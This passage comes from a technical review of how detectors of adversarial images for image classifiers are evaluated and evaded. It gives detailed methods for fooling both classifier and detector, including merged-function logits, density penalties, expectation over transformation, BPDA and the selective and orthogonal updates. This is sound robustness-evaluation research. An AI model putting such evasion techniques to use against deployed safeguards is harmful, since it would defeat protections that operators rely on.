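Two features of the experiment affect these figures. Feinman and colleagues altered some images at random, by about as much as the attack had altered the adversarial ones, and counted these noisy images as natural. This makes the test stricter, because the detector cannot score well just by noticing that an image has been altered. They also trained the regression that combines the two measures on examples from the same attacks that they used in the test, so their description of the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm is true only of the measures themselves.

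### Blurring

Li and Li's second proposal, which they called "overly simplistic", replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it and then classifies the blurred image. This corrects labels and does not reject anything, but a system could easily reject any image whose label changes after blurring.

Carlini and Wagner confirmed that blurring removes FGSM's adversarial changes. Blurring also removed the wrong label from 80% of the low-confidence images made by their own attack. High-confidence images could keep their wrong label after blurring, but only with three times the distortion.

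### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Raising the confidence had a far larger effect on a detector that Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018. It uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data seem to fill around a given point. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius of a search around one of them finds about twice as many neighbours. On a flat surface, it finds about four times as many, and in three-dimensional space about eight times. LID estimates the exponent (1, 2 or 3 in these cases) from the distances to the nearest neighbours:

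LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]

Here rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour in a batch of natural images, and k is the number of neighbours the detector considers. With three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the average logarithm is −0.69 and the LID is 1.4. With neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, the average is −0.14 and the LID is 7.1. An image has a high LID when its neighbours are about equally far away, as they might be if the image lies off to one side of the natural data.

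Athalye and colleagues describe the method as calculating a separate LID from the values in each layer of the network. A logistic regression, trained on natural and adversarial images, then uses these LIDs to decide whether an image is adversarial. Ma and colleagues had found significantly higher LIDs for adversarial examples from existing attacks. They told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant the method as a defence. But they had presented it as a robust way to detect adversarial examples, partly because they had tried to evade it themselves and failed.

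Athalye and colleagues tested two detectors by attacking the CIFAR-10 classifier alone, without trying to evade detection. They looked for high-confidence examples with a small L-infinity distortion. They had obtained one detector from Ma and colleagues, trained on images from the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, and had trained the other themselves on FGSM images. Both detectors had been effective against examples from other attacks.

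The attack changed no pixel value by more than 0.015, or about 4 levels out of 255, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector flagged 3% of these adversarial images and 2% of natural ones, which makes it almost useless against this attack.

Athalye and colleagues attribute the result to the higher confidence. But the attack also used a different distortion norm from the one used for the first detector's training examples, and they do not separate the two effects. Either way, not all adversarial examples have a high LID. A high LID may be a by-product of the attacks that Ma and colleagues used.

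### Training on one attack and testing on another

A detector trained on adversarial examples will eventually face an attack it was not trained on. Recent papers often test for this by training the detector on one attack and measuring how well it detects others.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, tested a detector this way on colour images. Their detector describes each image with 51 numbers and passes them to a small classifier. Nine of the numbers describe the image's spatial frequencies, and 39 describe how sharply and in which directions the brightness changes. Two more summarise edges and texture, and the last is an MMD score that compares the image with a reference set of natural ones. The detector does not use the classifier it protects, so it can guard any classifier but cannot determine whether an altered image would fool the one in use.

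The detector's accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.75% when the training and test attacks matched, and from 86.17% to 99.6% when they differed. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, a published collection of adversarial photographs.

Yang and colleagues present this as strong generalisation, but the lower accuracy, 86.17%, may overstate how well the detector catches adversarial images. If half the test images were natural and the detector wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would have caught only 74% of the adversarial ones.

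A test on MNIST shows which attacks cause the trouble. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, add small random noise to an image and record how much the outputs of the network's neurons change. They expect larger changes for adversarial images, which tend to lie near a decision boundary. The size of the overall change did not separate the two kinds of image completely, so a small network with 1,792 parameters learns from the full list of changes. They trained this network on FGSM, PGD or JSMA images, or on a mixture of the three, and tested each version on five attacks. The AUCs below are for a LeNet-5 classifier:

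| Attack in the test | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD | Trained on JSMA | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.923 | 0.994 |
| PGD | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.913 | 0.993 |
| JSMA | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.954 | 0.916 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.956 | 0.981 |
| DeepFool | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.967 | 0.985 |

Detectors trained on FGSM or PGD images worked very well against every attack except JSMA. Pu and colleagues explain that JSMA changes a few pixels heavily, while their random noise changes all of them slightly, so the noise is a poor probe for such changes. Adding JSMA images to the training mixture did not help. The AUC was 0.916, compared with 0.922 for training on FGSM alone.

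In the JSMA column, training on JSMA reduced the AUC on FGSM images from 0.994 to 0.923. This is contrary to what Pu and colleagues had hoped, which was that a detector trained on the most robust adversarial examples, meaning those least affected by noise, would also catch the less robust ones. The loss did not recur on a second MNIST network, where the detector trained on JSMA had an AUC of 0.998 on FGSM images. Detection of JSMA images was again weak, with AUCs between 0.912 and 0.947 whatever the training attack.

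JSMA images are not hard to detect in general. Pu and colleagues compared their detector, which was trained on FGSM, with an older one that makes random changes to the network and counts how often the label changes. On LeNet-5, the older detector scored 0.994 on JSMA and 0.962 on FGSM, while theirs scored 0.922 on JSMA and 0.994 on FGSM. If a paper tested only one of these attacks, the choice of attack would determine which detector ranked first.

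The best detector on JSMA in that comparison, by Zhao and colleagues, had an AUC of 0.998. It measures how hard an image is to attack. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes a detector of this type called "attack as defence", or A2D. The defender attacks each incoming image with a method such as BIM or JSMA and counts the steps until the label changes. An adversarial image usually needs fewer steps than a natural one because it already lies close to a boundary. The detector compares the count with those for known images, using either the nearest cases or the distance from the average. In the tests by Pu and colleagues, the detector by Zhao and colleagues scored at least 0.978 on all five attacks with LeNet-5.

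Morimoto and colleagues mainly wanted to recover the correct label after detection, but their measurements also show how much this approach depends on the attack. They attacked adversarial MNIST images a second time with BIM and recorded the average L2 change that restored the correct digit. For comparison, BIM needed an average L2 change of 2.49 to fool the classifier on natural digits.

| Attack that made the adversarial image | Mean L2 change by that attack | Mean L2 change to restore the digit |
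|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.40 | 0.0006 |
| FGSM | 4.34 | 0.005 |
| JSMA | 2.96 | 0.009 |
| BIM | 2.49 | 0.016 |
| LocalSearch | 7.15 | 0.14 |
| DeepFool | 1.80 | 0.18 |

LocalSearch is a black-box attack that alters a few pixels at a time and uses only the classifier's scores. All six attacks produced images that were easier to change than natural digits, by factors ranging from about 13 for DeepFool to about 4,000 for Carlini–Wagner.

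The FGSM figure shows that this signal comes from the attack using barely more distortion than it needed. The images had moved a long way from the originals, yet a tiny change was enough to undo the attack. FGSM with a fixed epsilon of 0.3 would often move an image much further past the decision boundary, as would the Carlini–Wagner attack with a high κ, so a zero-knowledge test of A2D should include such examples.

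## Perfect knowledge: putting the detector into the attack's objective

Nothing in an ordinary attack steers the image away from detection, but an attacker who knows the detector can add that requirement. In the slides for their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner put the idea in its simplest form:

minimise d(x, x′) + L(x′) + M(x′)

Here d is the distance from the natural image, L is the classifier's loss for the target label, and M is a loss for the detector, which is low when the detector accepts the image.

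Choosing M is the hard part because a detector's decision is a yes or a no, which gives no gradient to follow. The evaluator needs a quantity that falls smoothly as the image gets closer to acceptance. Carlini and Wagner built different quantities for different kinds of detector, and found that the most obvious choice often made a defence look much more robust than it was. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector may appear effective against fixed attacks but fail once the attack's objective includes the detector's score.

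### Merging the detector with the classifier

The extra-class detector from *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse et al., 2017) is already a single classifier with eleven classes, so attacking it needs no new construction. Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack on this network directly, with a wrong digit as the target. The attack's loss compares the target's logit with the largest other logit. Because the other logits include the one for the adversarial class, an image that minimises the loss also stays out of that class. The attack succeeded every time, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.26, compared with 2.05 on the unprotected network.

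The detector by Gong and colleagues is a separate network, so Carlini and Wagner first merged it with the classifier. Their merged function G has eleven outputs:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for each of the ten digits

G(x)₁₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Z_F(x)ᵢ is the classifier's logit for digit i. Z_D(x) is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector labels the image adversarial and negative when it labels the image natural. The extra class scores higher than every digit if Z_D is positive, because the multiplier exceeds 1, and lower than the top digit if Z_D is negative, because the multiplier is below 1. The attacker can then attack G as an ordinary eleven-class network, with one of the ten digits as the target.

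Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label a 3 as an 8, and that the other eight digits always have lower logits than these two. With κ, the required confidence, set to 0, the search might pass through these stages:

| Stage | Logit for "3" | Logit for "8" | Detector logit | Extra-class score | Loss for target "8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 5 | 2 | −0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Classifier fooled, detector not | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 7 | 2 |
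| Both fooled | 2 | 5 | −0.4 | 3 | 0 |

At the first stage, the highest-scoring class other than the target is "3", so the gradient comes from the classifier. At the second, it is the extra class, with a score of 1.4 × 5 = 7, and the gradient also comes from the detector. The loss reaches zero only when "8" scores higher than both. With a larger κ, "8" must exceed the extra class, as well as the other digits, by a larger margin. If κ = 1 and the logit for "8" is 5, the detector's logit must be −0.2 or lower.

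The construction works only if the largest class logit is positive, a condition that Carlini and Wagner do not state. Suppose the class logits were −8 and −5 instead of 2 and 5. A detector logit of 0.4 would give the extra class 1.4 × −5 = −7, so an image that the detector rejects would count as accepted. A detector logit of −0.4 would give it 0.6 × −5 = −3, so an image that the detector accepts would count as rejected. Adding 10 to every class logit fixes this example without changing the classifier's probabilities, but an evaluator must check that the largest logit stays positive for every image the search visits.

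Carlini and Wagner chose this function because it is mostly linear, so a single value of c, the weight on the loss, can work throughout the attack. Their attack on G evaded Gong and colleagues' detector every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31. Later researchers have reused the idea on their own detectors. For example, *MetaAdvDet* (2019) combines its classifier and detector into one model with an extra label, then attacks it with an iterative form of FGSM or the Carlini–Wagner attack.

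### Two earlier tests by the detectors' designers

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, had already attacked their own detector and concluded that it was robust. In what they called a second-round attack, they used the detector's gradient to further alter images that already fooled the classifier. On MNIST the detector still labelled all of these images adversarial. It also labelled every natural digit adversarial after they altered it in the same way, but they did not regard this as a problem because they mainly wanted to block attacks.

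The second round attacked the two networks one after the other, and the MNIST results come from gradient-sign attacks. Such an attack adds another pattern of equal pixel shifts to an image that already has one, and the detector had learned to recognise such patterns. The attack on the merged function can instead discard the first change and search for a different one that meets both conditions. The attack therefore explains the difference between complete failure and complete success, although Carlini and Wagner also had to rebuild the detector.

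In the same paper, a detector trained on adversarial CIFAR-10 images with an epsilon of 0.03 flagged almost all such images, but only 0.3% of those with an epsilon of 0.01. Gong and colleagues found similar results on MNIST. They don't say how many of the images with smaller changes still fooled the classifier, so these were not necessarily successful attacks. But the results pointed to the weakness, because the detector accepted many images close to the ones it rejected.

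Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, came closer to a full test. They modified BIM so that each step uses both networks:

x ← clip( x + α[(1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det)] )

J_cls is the classifier's loss for the correct label and J_det is the detector's loss for the label "adversarial", so raising both pushes both networks toward errors. The weight σ ranges from 0, where the attack ignores the detector, to 1, where it ignores the classifier. If the two signs agree at a pixel, the pixel moves by the full step α. If they disagree and σ is 0.3, it moves by 0.4α in the direction that fools the classifier. So for any σ below 0.5, the classifier determines the direction of each pixel's step and the detector affects only its length.

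On CIFAR-10, with σ at 0.3 or 0.4 and no pixel value changed by more than 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to below 30% while the detector did little better than chance. Metzen and colleagues left out images that the classifier still labelled correctly, because the detector accepts most natural images and an attack with σ near 1 could otherwise score well by leaving the image unchanged.

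They then retrained the detector against this attack, generating new images throughout training with a random σ. The retrained detector stayed above 70% accuracy for every σ. They suggested that retraining may shrink the subset of classifier-fooling images that also fool the detector, and may scatter those that remain, so that gradient methods have trouble finding them.

If the second reason is correct, a better search might still succeed. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector of this design through the merged function, the detector failed completely, and the mean distortion on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.169 to 0.227. But they say they trained it the same way as Gong and colleagues' detector, on a fixed set of adversarial images, so their result doesn't show how the retrained version would have done.

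Carlini and Wagner found that, of the ten schemes, those using a second network, or extra layers of the first, were the least effective. They reasoned that since adversarial examples can fool one classifier, they can plausibly fool a classifier and a detector. A neural detector is itself a two-label classifier, trained by gradient descent on a limited sample of images. It has its own input gradient, and small changes to an image in the right direction can change its output greatly. Adding a detector shrinks the set of successful adversarial images, as Metzen and colleagues argued, but on MNIST the nearest ones the attack found were only 10 to 13% further from the originals than without it.

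Researchers now often include the detector in the objectives of several attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026) trains its detector on PGD images and then evaluates it with FGSM, PGD, an attack modelled on Auto-PGD and one modelled on Carlini–Wagner. All four objectives contain a term that favours images that the detector labels clean.

### Adding a penalty for low density

The kernel-density detector by Feinman and colleagues has no logit to merge, only a score that is low for untypical images. Carlini and Wagner kept their original loss ℓ for the classifier and added a second loss for the detector:

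minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·(ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′))

ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log K(x′) − m, 0 )

K(x′) is the density score, and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty is therefore zero once the altered image looks more typical than half the training digits. Suppose the median density is 0.3, so that m = −ln(0.3) ≈ 1.2. An image with a density of 0.01 has a −log K of about 4.6, so its penalty is 4.6 − 1.2 = 3.4. If the attack raises the density to 0.3, the penalty falls to zero, and raising the density further does not reduce it.

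This target is demanding because a detector with its threshold at the median would reject about half of all natural digits. An image that reaches the median will therefore pass at any threshold a designer could reasonably use.

The logarithm keeps the gradient useful when the image is far from acceptance. Suppose only one training image is near enough to matter, at a distance of 3σ, where σ is the detector's bandwidth. It contributes e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001, to the density. Moving the attacked image 0.1σ closer adds only another 0.0001, which would barely affect an optimiser, but it lowers the negative logarithm from 9 to 8.41.

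Carlini and Wagner ran the attack in two phases:

1. They solved the original problem, without the penalty, to find an adversarial example that fooled the classifier. The detector would typically reject it.
2. They started from that image and minimised the full objective until the detector accepted it.

The split lets the attacker choose a different c for each phase, which is useful because the weight that first pushes an image across the decision boundary may not suit the search for a typical-looking one. To save time, the attack also estimates the density from 100 random training images rather than all of them.

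On MNIST, the attack produced images that the detector accepted, but the mean distortion rose to 3.81. Carlini and Wagner think the detector did relatively well because it is, in effect, a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a neural network to extract features. An altered 3 has to get the label "8" and also resemble genuine 8s in those features.

The same construction works inside a fixed budget. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector that compares a whole batch of images with natural ones. It tests the detector with a version of PGD that maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic, while keeping every pixel within epsilon of its original value. The subtraction gives the two terms a fixed relative weight, and Bryniarski and colleagues criticise this kind of objective because the attack may use up its budget driving one term far lower than necessary while the other condition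 remains unmet.

### Treating a blur as another layer

Blurring is the easiest of these defences to include. A 3-by-3 average is the same operation as a convolutional layer with nine fixed weights of 1/9. Carlini and Wagner put this layer at the front of the network, which gives

F′(x) = F(blur(x))

and ran their ordinary attack on F′. The gradient passes back through the averages to the original pixels without any special treatment. The mean distortion did not increase at all.

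The distortion tripled in the zero-knowledge test because the attacker did not know about the blur. An attacker who does know can optimise for the blurred image from the start.

Attacking F′ guarantees a wrong label only after blurring. If the system rejects images whose labels differ before and after blurring, the attack has to fool F and F′ together. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested feature squeezing, a detector of this kind that compares the classifier's outputs on an image and on simplified copies of it. They generated images that received the same wrong label with and without the simplification, which kept the difference between outputs below the detector's threshold.

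They also attacked the parts separately on MNIST. One was a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Against a 3-by-3 filter the mean distortion was 1.29, slightly below the 1.38 they needed with no defence, so the filter gave no protection. A 5-by-5 filter more than halved the distortion, to 0.61. Such a large filter probably erases parts of the thinner strokes, leaving the classifier less of the digit to recognise.

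### Reading the distortion

The table gives Carlini and Wagner's results for MNIST when the attacker knows the detector:

| Detector | How the attack includes it | Mean L2 distortion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.05 | – |
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | Attacks the eleven-class network | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | Merged function | 2.31 | 13% |
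| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | Penalty, in two phases | 3.81 | 86% |
| 3-by-3 blur (Li and Li) | Extra layer | No increase | 0% |

Because the attack has no limit on distortion, a success rate near 100% is not very informative. An attacker could always turn a 3 into a real 8, which any detector should accept. If the detector increases the distortion that attacks need, some of them would now fail at a given limit.

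Suppose five hypothetical digits need L2 changes of 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.05 to fool an unprotected classifier, for a mean of 2.05. A detector that adds 10% to each raises them to 1.32, 1.76, 2.2, 2.64 and 3.36. At a budget of 2.1, the attacker succeeds on three digits without the detector and two with it. At a budget of 1.9, the attacker succeeds on two digits either way. If the detector added 86% to each instead, the smallest change would be 2.23, and every attack would fail at 2.1. Real detectors do not raise every required change by the same proportion, so the mean alone cannot give the success rate at a particular budget.

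The measured distances are only upper bounds, so part of the increase for kernel density may come from a harder optimisation problem, and a better attack could reduce it.

Carlini and Wagner judged that people begin to notice the changes at a distortion of about 3.81, which is about 0.14 per pixel if spread evenly over the image. They needed a mean distortion of 3.68 against the dropout detector and described it as close to that level. He and colleagues needed a similar mean, 3.86, against a defence that reduces every pixel to black or white, but they called it "still very small". Both descriptions are the researchers' own impressions of sample images, and neither team reports a test with other viewers. It also matters what the viewer has to notice, because a person can see that someone has tampered with a digit and still read it correctly.

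Carlini and Wagner concluded that five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added only a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. They do not list the detectors in each group, though kernel density clearly belongs to the last, since it had already failed on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who ignored it. The detectors are grouped by how much harder they made the attack, not by the share of ordinary adversarial examples they catch. Two of the best on the latter measure, the extra class and the separate network, added very little robustness.

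Combining detectors does not stop these attacks. He et al. attacked a combination of three independently proposed detectors and needed only slightly more distortion than for the strongest one alone. Evidently, many images that fool the strongest detector can fool the others with little further change.

### Whether a larger distortion counts as success

Some designers answer that a detector's purpose is to force the attacker to make a larger change. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) concedes that a white-box attack with no limit on the size of the change could move every test image into a chosen wrong class undetected. It still considers the detector useful because the attacker needs a larger change than would be needed to fool the classifier alone. It adds that an attack takes hundreds of optimisation steps, while the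 detector needs a single pass through the network.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) makes a similar argument for a detector that examines an attacker's queries. One adaptive attack evaded the detector only by adding a large amount of noise, which the paper says "defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack".

The argument is sound if the designer states a budget in advance. If no attack succeeds within an L2 distance of 3, the detector meets a claim about that distance, even if attacks succeed at 4. However, the evidence for such a claim has to come from the best attack available. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* concludes from the noise in one adaptive attack that any other would need a similar amount, but an attack with a different objective might need much less. The attack on the merged function succeeded against a detector that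 had completely resisted its designers' own attack.

A percentage increase in distortion can also be large without being useful. The detector by Metzen et al. raised the distortion on CIFAR-10 by 34%, but Carlini and Wagner still could not tell the altered images from the originals. The saving in computation is likewise small when an attacker needs only one successful image, since He et al. spent at most three minutes on each of theirs.

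Kernel density on MNIST is the best case for the designers, because it nearly doubled the distortion, from a distance of 2.05 to 3.81, and made some changes visible. But visible changes help only if a person looks at the image, and many systems use a classifier so that nobody has to. Without a human check, an altered 3 that passes the detector and gets the label "8" does the same damage at either distance.

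## Why a detector-aware attack can fail when the detector is weak

An attack can include the detector in its objective and still be a poor attack. When it fails, few nearby images may fool both the classifier and the detector, or the search may have missed them. On MNIST, for example, the dropout detector caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first perfect-knowledge attack, but their second attack fooled it 98% of the time.

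### Two attacks on the dropout detector

The detector rejects an image if the uncertainty U, measured over 30 runs with different units switched off, exceeds a threshold τ of 0.02. Carlini and Wagner first tried the merged function that had defeated a separate detection network. They gave the extra "adversarial" class the score

G(x)₁₁ = (1 + U(x) − τ) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

which is the earlier formula with U(x) − τ in place of the detection network's logit. It describes the detector's decision correctly, as long as the largest logit is positive, but it is hard to optimise. The separate network produced a logit, whereas U comes from probabilities, which barely change when they are close to 0 or 1.

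When half the runs are confident of "3" and half are confident of "8", for instance, U is high but its gradient is tiny. The gradient therefore varies enormously during the search, and no single value of c, the weight on the loss, works throughout. Carlini and Wagner based their original attack on logits to avoid the same problem.

For the second attack, Carlini and Wagner removed the uncertainty from the objective. They sampled K versions of the network, each with its own fixed set of units switched off, and added up the ordinary attack loss for all of them:

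ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ max( max_{i≠t} Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ − Zⱼ(x′)_t, −κ )

Suppose the score for "3" exceeds the score for the target "8" by 3 in one sampled network and by 1 in another, while "8" scores 0.5 higher than "3" in a third. At κ = 0, the losses are 3, 1 and 0. The two networks that still score "3" higher both supply a useful gradient, regardless of their confidence. Once enough sampled networks classify the image as "8", new random draws will probably do so too, and the uncertainty falls.

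At such a strict threshold, the detector can reject an image even when every run gives it the same label. If half the runs gave "8" a probability of 100% and the other half gave "8" 60% and "3" 40%, the uncertainty would be 0.08 and the detector would reject the image. A larger κ helps the attack because it makes every run more confident.

Carlini and Wagner say the successful attack's mean distortion, 3.68, is the largest that any of the ten defences required. However, they report 3.81 for kernel density on MNIST, and later call kernel density the most effective defence on that dataset. The claim fits their CIFAR-10 results, where dropout raised the distortion about fivefold, to 1.1, and kernel density failed completely.

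### Gradient masking

The first attack failed because its gradients were of little use. This also happens with gradient masking, a term that Athalye and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Papernot and colleagues. Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training. In other cases the designer builds in a step that makes masking unavoidable, and Athalye and colleagues call the result "obfuscated gradients".

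"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Most of these defences try to label adversarial images correctly instead of detecting them, but a detector can also contain steps that obfuscate gradients.

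#### Random steps

If a defence uses random numbers, one gradient calculation reflects only one draw, and the next draw may favour a different direction. The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

Here r stands for the random numbers and E for the average over them. The method is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and the second attack on dropout uses the same idea.

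One of the nine defences randomly switches off units in every layer, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack that averaged over 10 random draws at each step, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each photograph. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left an accuracy of 32.8% because the attack images worked mainly on those patterns. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues averaged over the whole range of patterns and reduced the accuracy to zero.

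#### Steps without a usable gradient

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, compares an image with simplified copies of it. One simplification that can be used on MNIST makes every pixel fully black or fully white. Pixels of 0.30 and 0.31 both become 0, so a tiny change to the input has no effect on the output. The gradient of this step is zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows it will leave the image unchanged. A tester could easily mistake the failed attack for evidence that the detector is robust.

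Athalye and colleagues' remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to calculate the output, but when it calculates the gradient, it replaces the troublesome step with a similar function that has a useful gradient. If the step returns something close to its input, the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.30, and the classifier's score for the correct digit falls by 2 when the simplified pixel goes from black to white. The true gradient is zero. Using the identity as the replacement gives an estimated gradient of −2, so the attack brightens the pixel. After five steps of 0.05, the pixel reaches 0.55, the simplified pixel turns white, and the score falls by 2. The score doesn't change during the first few steps, which is one reason BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary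 attack.

The attack should use the replacement only to calculate gradients. If it also used the replacement to calculate the output, it would be attacking a different system from the real one. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement for both worked far less well against one defence and not at all against another.

They used the identity to attack a defence that reduces the number of brightness levels in ImageNet photographs. The black-and-white step is an extreme case of that reduction. A year earlier, He and colleagues had got past both the black-and-white step and the full feature-squeezing detector, so the missing gradient had not made either secure.

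#### Long calculations

Gradients can also shrink to nothing or grow very large when a defence repeats a calculation many times. Defense-GAN, which its designers tested on MNIST, uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into an image of a digit. The defence searches for the generated digit closest to the input and classifies that digit. An attacker who calculates a gradient through the whole search may not get a useful one.

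Athalye and colleagues searched over z instead and found generated digits that were close to natural ones but that the classifier mislabelled. If the defence's own search were perfect, it would return these images unchanged and so offer no protection against them. In practice that search is imperfect and often altered the images enough to spoil the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining accuracy depends on errors in the defence's search, and a better attack might reduce it further.

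### Wasted perturbation

An attack can also fail when every gradient is correct. The usual objective adds the classifier's loss to the detector's score, multiplied by a weight λ:

minimise L(x′) + λ·g(x′), within the perturbation budget

L is low when the classifier gives the target label, and g is negative when the detector accepts the image. Bryniarski and colleagues found that attacks that minimize L and g together often push one much lower than necessary while the other condition remains unmet. They call this perturbation waste.

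In a simplified case, the attacker can change only two pixels, by amounts a and b, with a total L2 change of at most 1. The classifier gives the target label when its score, 0.6 − a, is below zero, and the detector accepts the image when its score, 0.6 − 3b, is below zero. The attacker therefore needs a above 0.6 and b above 0.2, which is well within the limit. But if the attack minimises the sum of the two scores, with λ = 1, the best solution is a = 0.32 and b = 0.95. Most of the change goes to lowering the detector's score, which reaches −2.25, far below what acceptance requires. The classifier's score is still 0.28, so the attack fails to fool the classifier.

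In this example, any λ between about 0.07 and 0.44 would work. An attacker who does not know this range has to search for it. In a real network the range can also change during the attack, so a λ that works at the start may not work by the end.

#### The selective update

Bryniarski and colleagues' first solution replaces λ with a check of the classifier's label at each step. If the label is not yet the target, the attack follows the gradient of the classifier's loss and ignores the detector. Otherwise, it follows the gradient of the detector's score.

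In the two-pixel case, the attack first raises a to just above 0.6 and then b to just above 0.2. The total change is √(0.6² + 0.2²), or about 0.63, well below the limit of 1. The method also works when one gradient is much larger than the other, because the attack never adds the two gradients.

#### The orthogonal update

The classifier's gradient and the detector's gradient often point in nearly opposite directions. A step that fools the classifier then makes the image easier to detect, the next step reverses that change, and the attack alternates between the two without making progress.

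The second solution removes from one gradient its component along the other. If u is the gradient the attack wants to follow and v is the other one, the attack uses

u − (u·v / v·v) v

With gradients u = (1, 0) and v = (−0.8, 0.6), u·v is −0.8 and v·v is 1, so removing the component of u along v gives (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48). This vector is at right angles to v, so a small step along it barely changes the score whose gradient is v. The step still makes progress along u, but less than a step of the same length directly along u. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the result would be the zero vector.

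Bryniarski and colleagues' printed formula is ambiguous. In the usual notation for projections, it would give (1.8, 0), which only lengthens u. They almost certainly intended the version above, because they state that the result should be at right angles to the other gradient.

### Four detectors that had seemed strong

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their updates on four published detectors:

- The honeypot defence trains the classifier to respond to planted patterns. Attacks tend to find these patterns because they are an easy way to change the label, and the detector looks for the neuron activity they cause.
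- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network to recognise adversarial images from the values in the classifier's dense layers, where every unit connects to every unit in the layer before.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a second one that first applies a wavelet transform to the image.
- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels, using statistics designed to find hidden messages.

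The table gives the share of targeted attacks that fooled both classifier and detector. No pixel value changed by more than 0.01, and each detector's threshold rejected 5% of natural images.

| Detector | Dataset | Originally reported | Selective update | Orthogonal update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DLA | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| SID | CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
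| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | Not run | 98.8% |

Neither update was always better. If Bryniarski and colleagues had tried only the orthogonal update, DLA would have appeared to stop 63% of attacks. With a budget of 0.031, every attack they ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. They sent their adversarial images to the designers of the honeypot defence and DLA, who confirmed the results. This check was useful because a mistake in rebuilding a detector can make it easier to evade.

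The original steganalysis detector was difficult to run, so Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with a small neural network in place of its ensemble of simpler classifiers and a smooth approximation of a counting step. Their result tests whether the pixel statistics can identify adversarial images, and is less direct evidence about the original detector as a whole.

With the threshold set to reject half of all natural images, which would make a detector almost unusable, the orthogonal update still succeeded 93% of the time against the honeypot defence at a budget of 0.01. The figure in the accompanying text is more than 99.9%, which does not match the table of results. Against DLA at the same budget, the better update succeeded 44% of the time.

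These results show that the detectors were weak, but they don't isolate the benefit of the new updates. The published tables compare the updates with the designers' original figures, not with a weighted sum that uses a carefully chosen λ and the same number of steps. Some of the improvement might have come simply from including the detector properly in the attack.

None of the four re-tests used MNIST, although the original tests of the honeypot defence and DLA had included it. The steganalysis detector's designers had avoided MNIST because they thought its images were too small to supply enough pairs of neighbouring pixels.

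### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and bypassed all of them, although most had already been tested with an adaptive attack. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

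The thirteen defenses include both classifiers and detectors. "The Odds are Odd", by Roth and colleagues, proposes a statistical test for detecting adversarial examples. To defeat it, Tramèr and colleagues made two changes to the attack's objective that matter for detectors generally.

#### Using a loss that measures success

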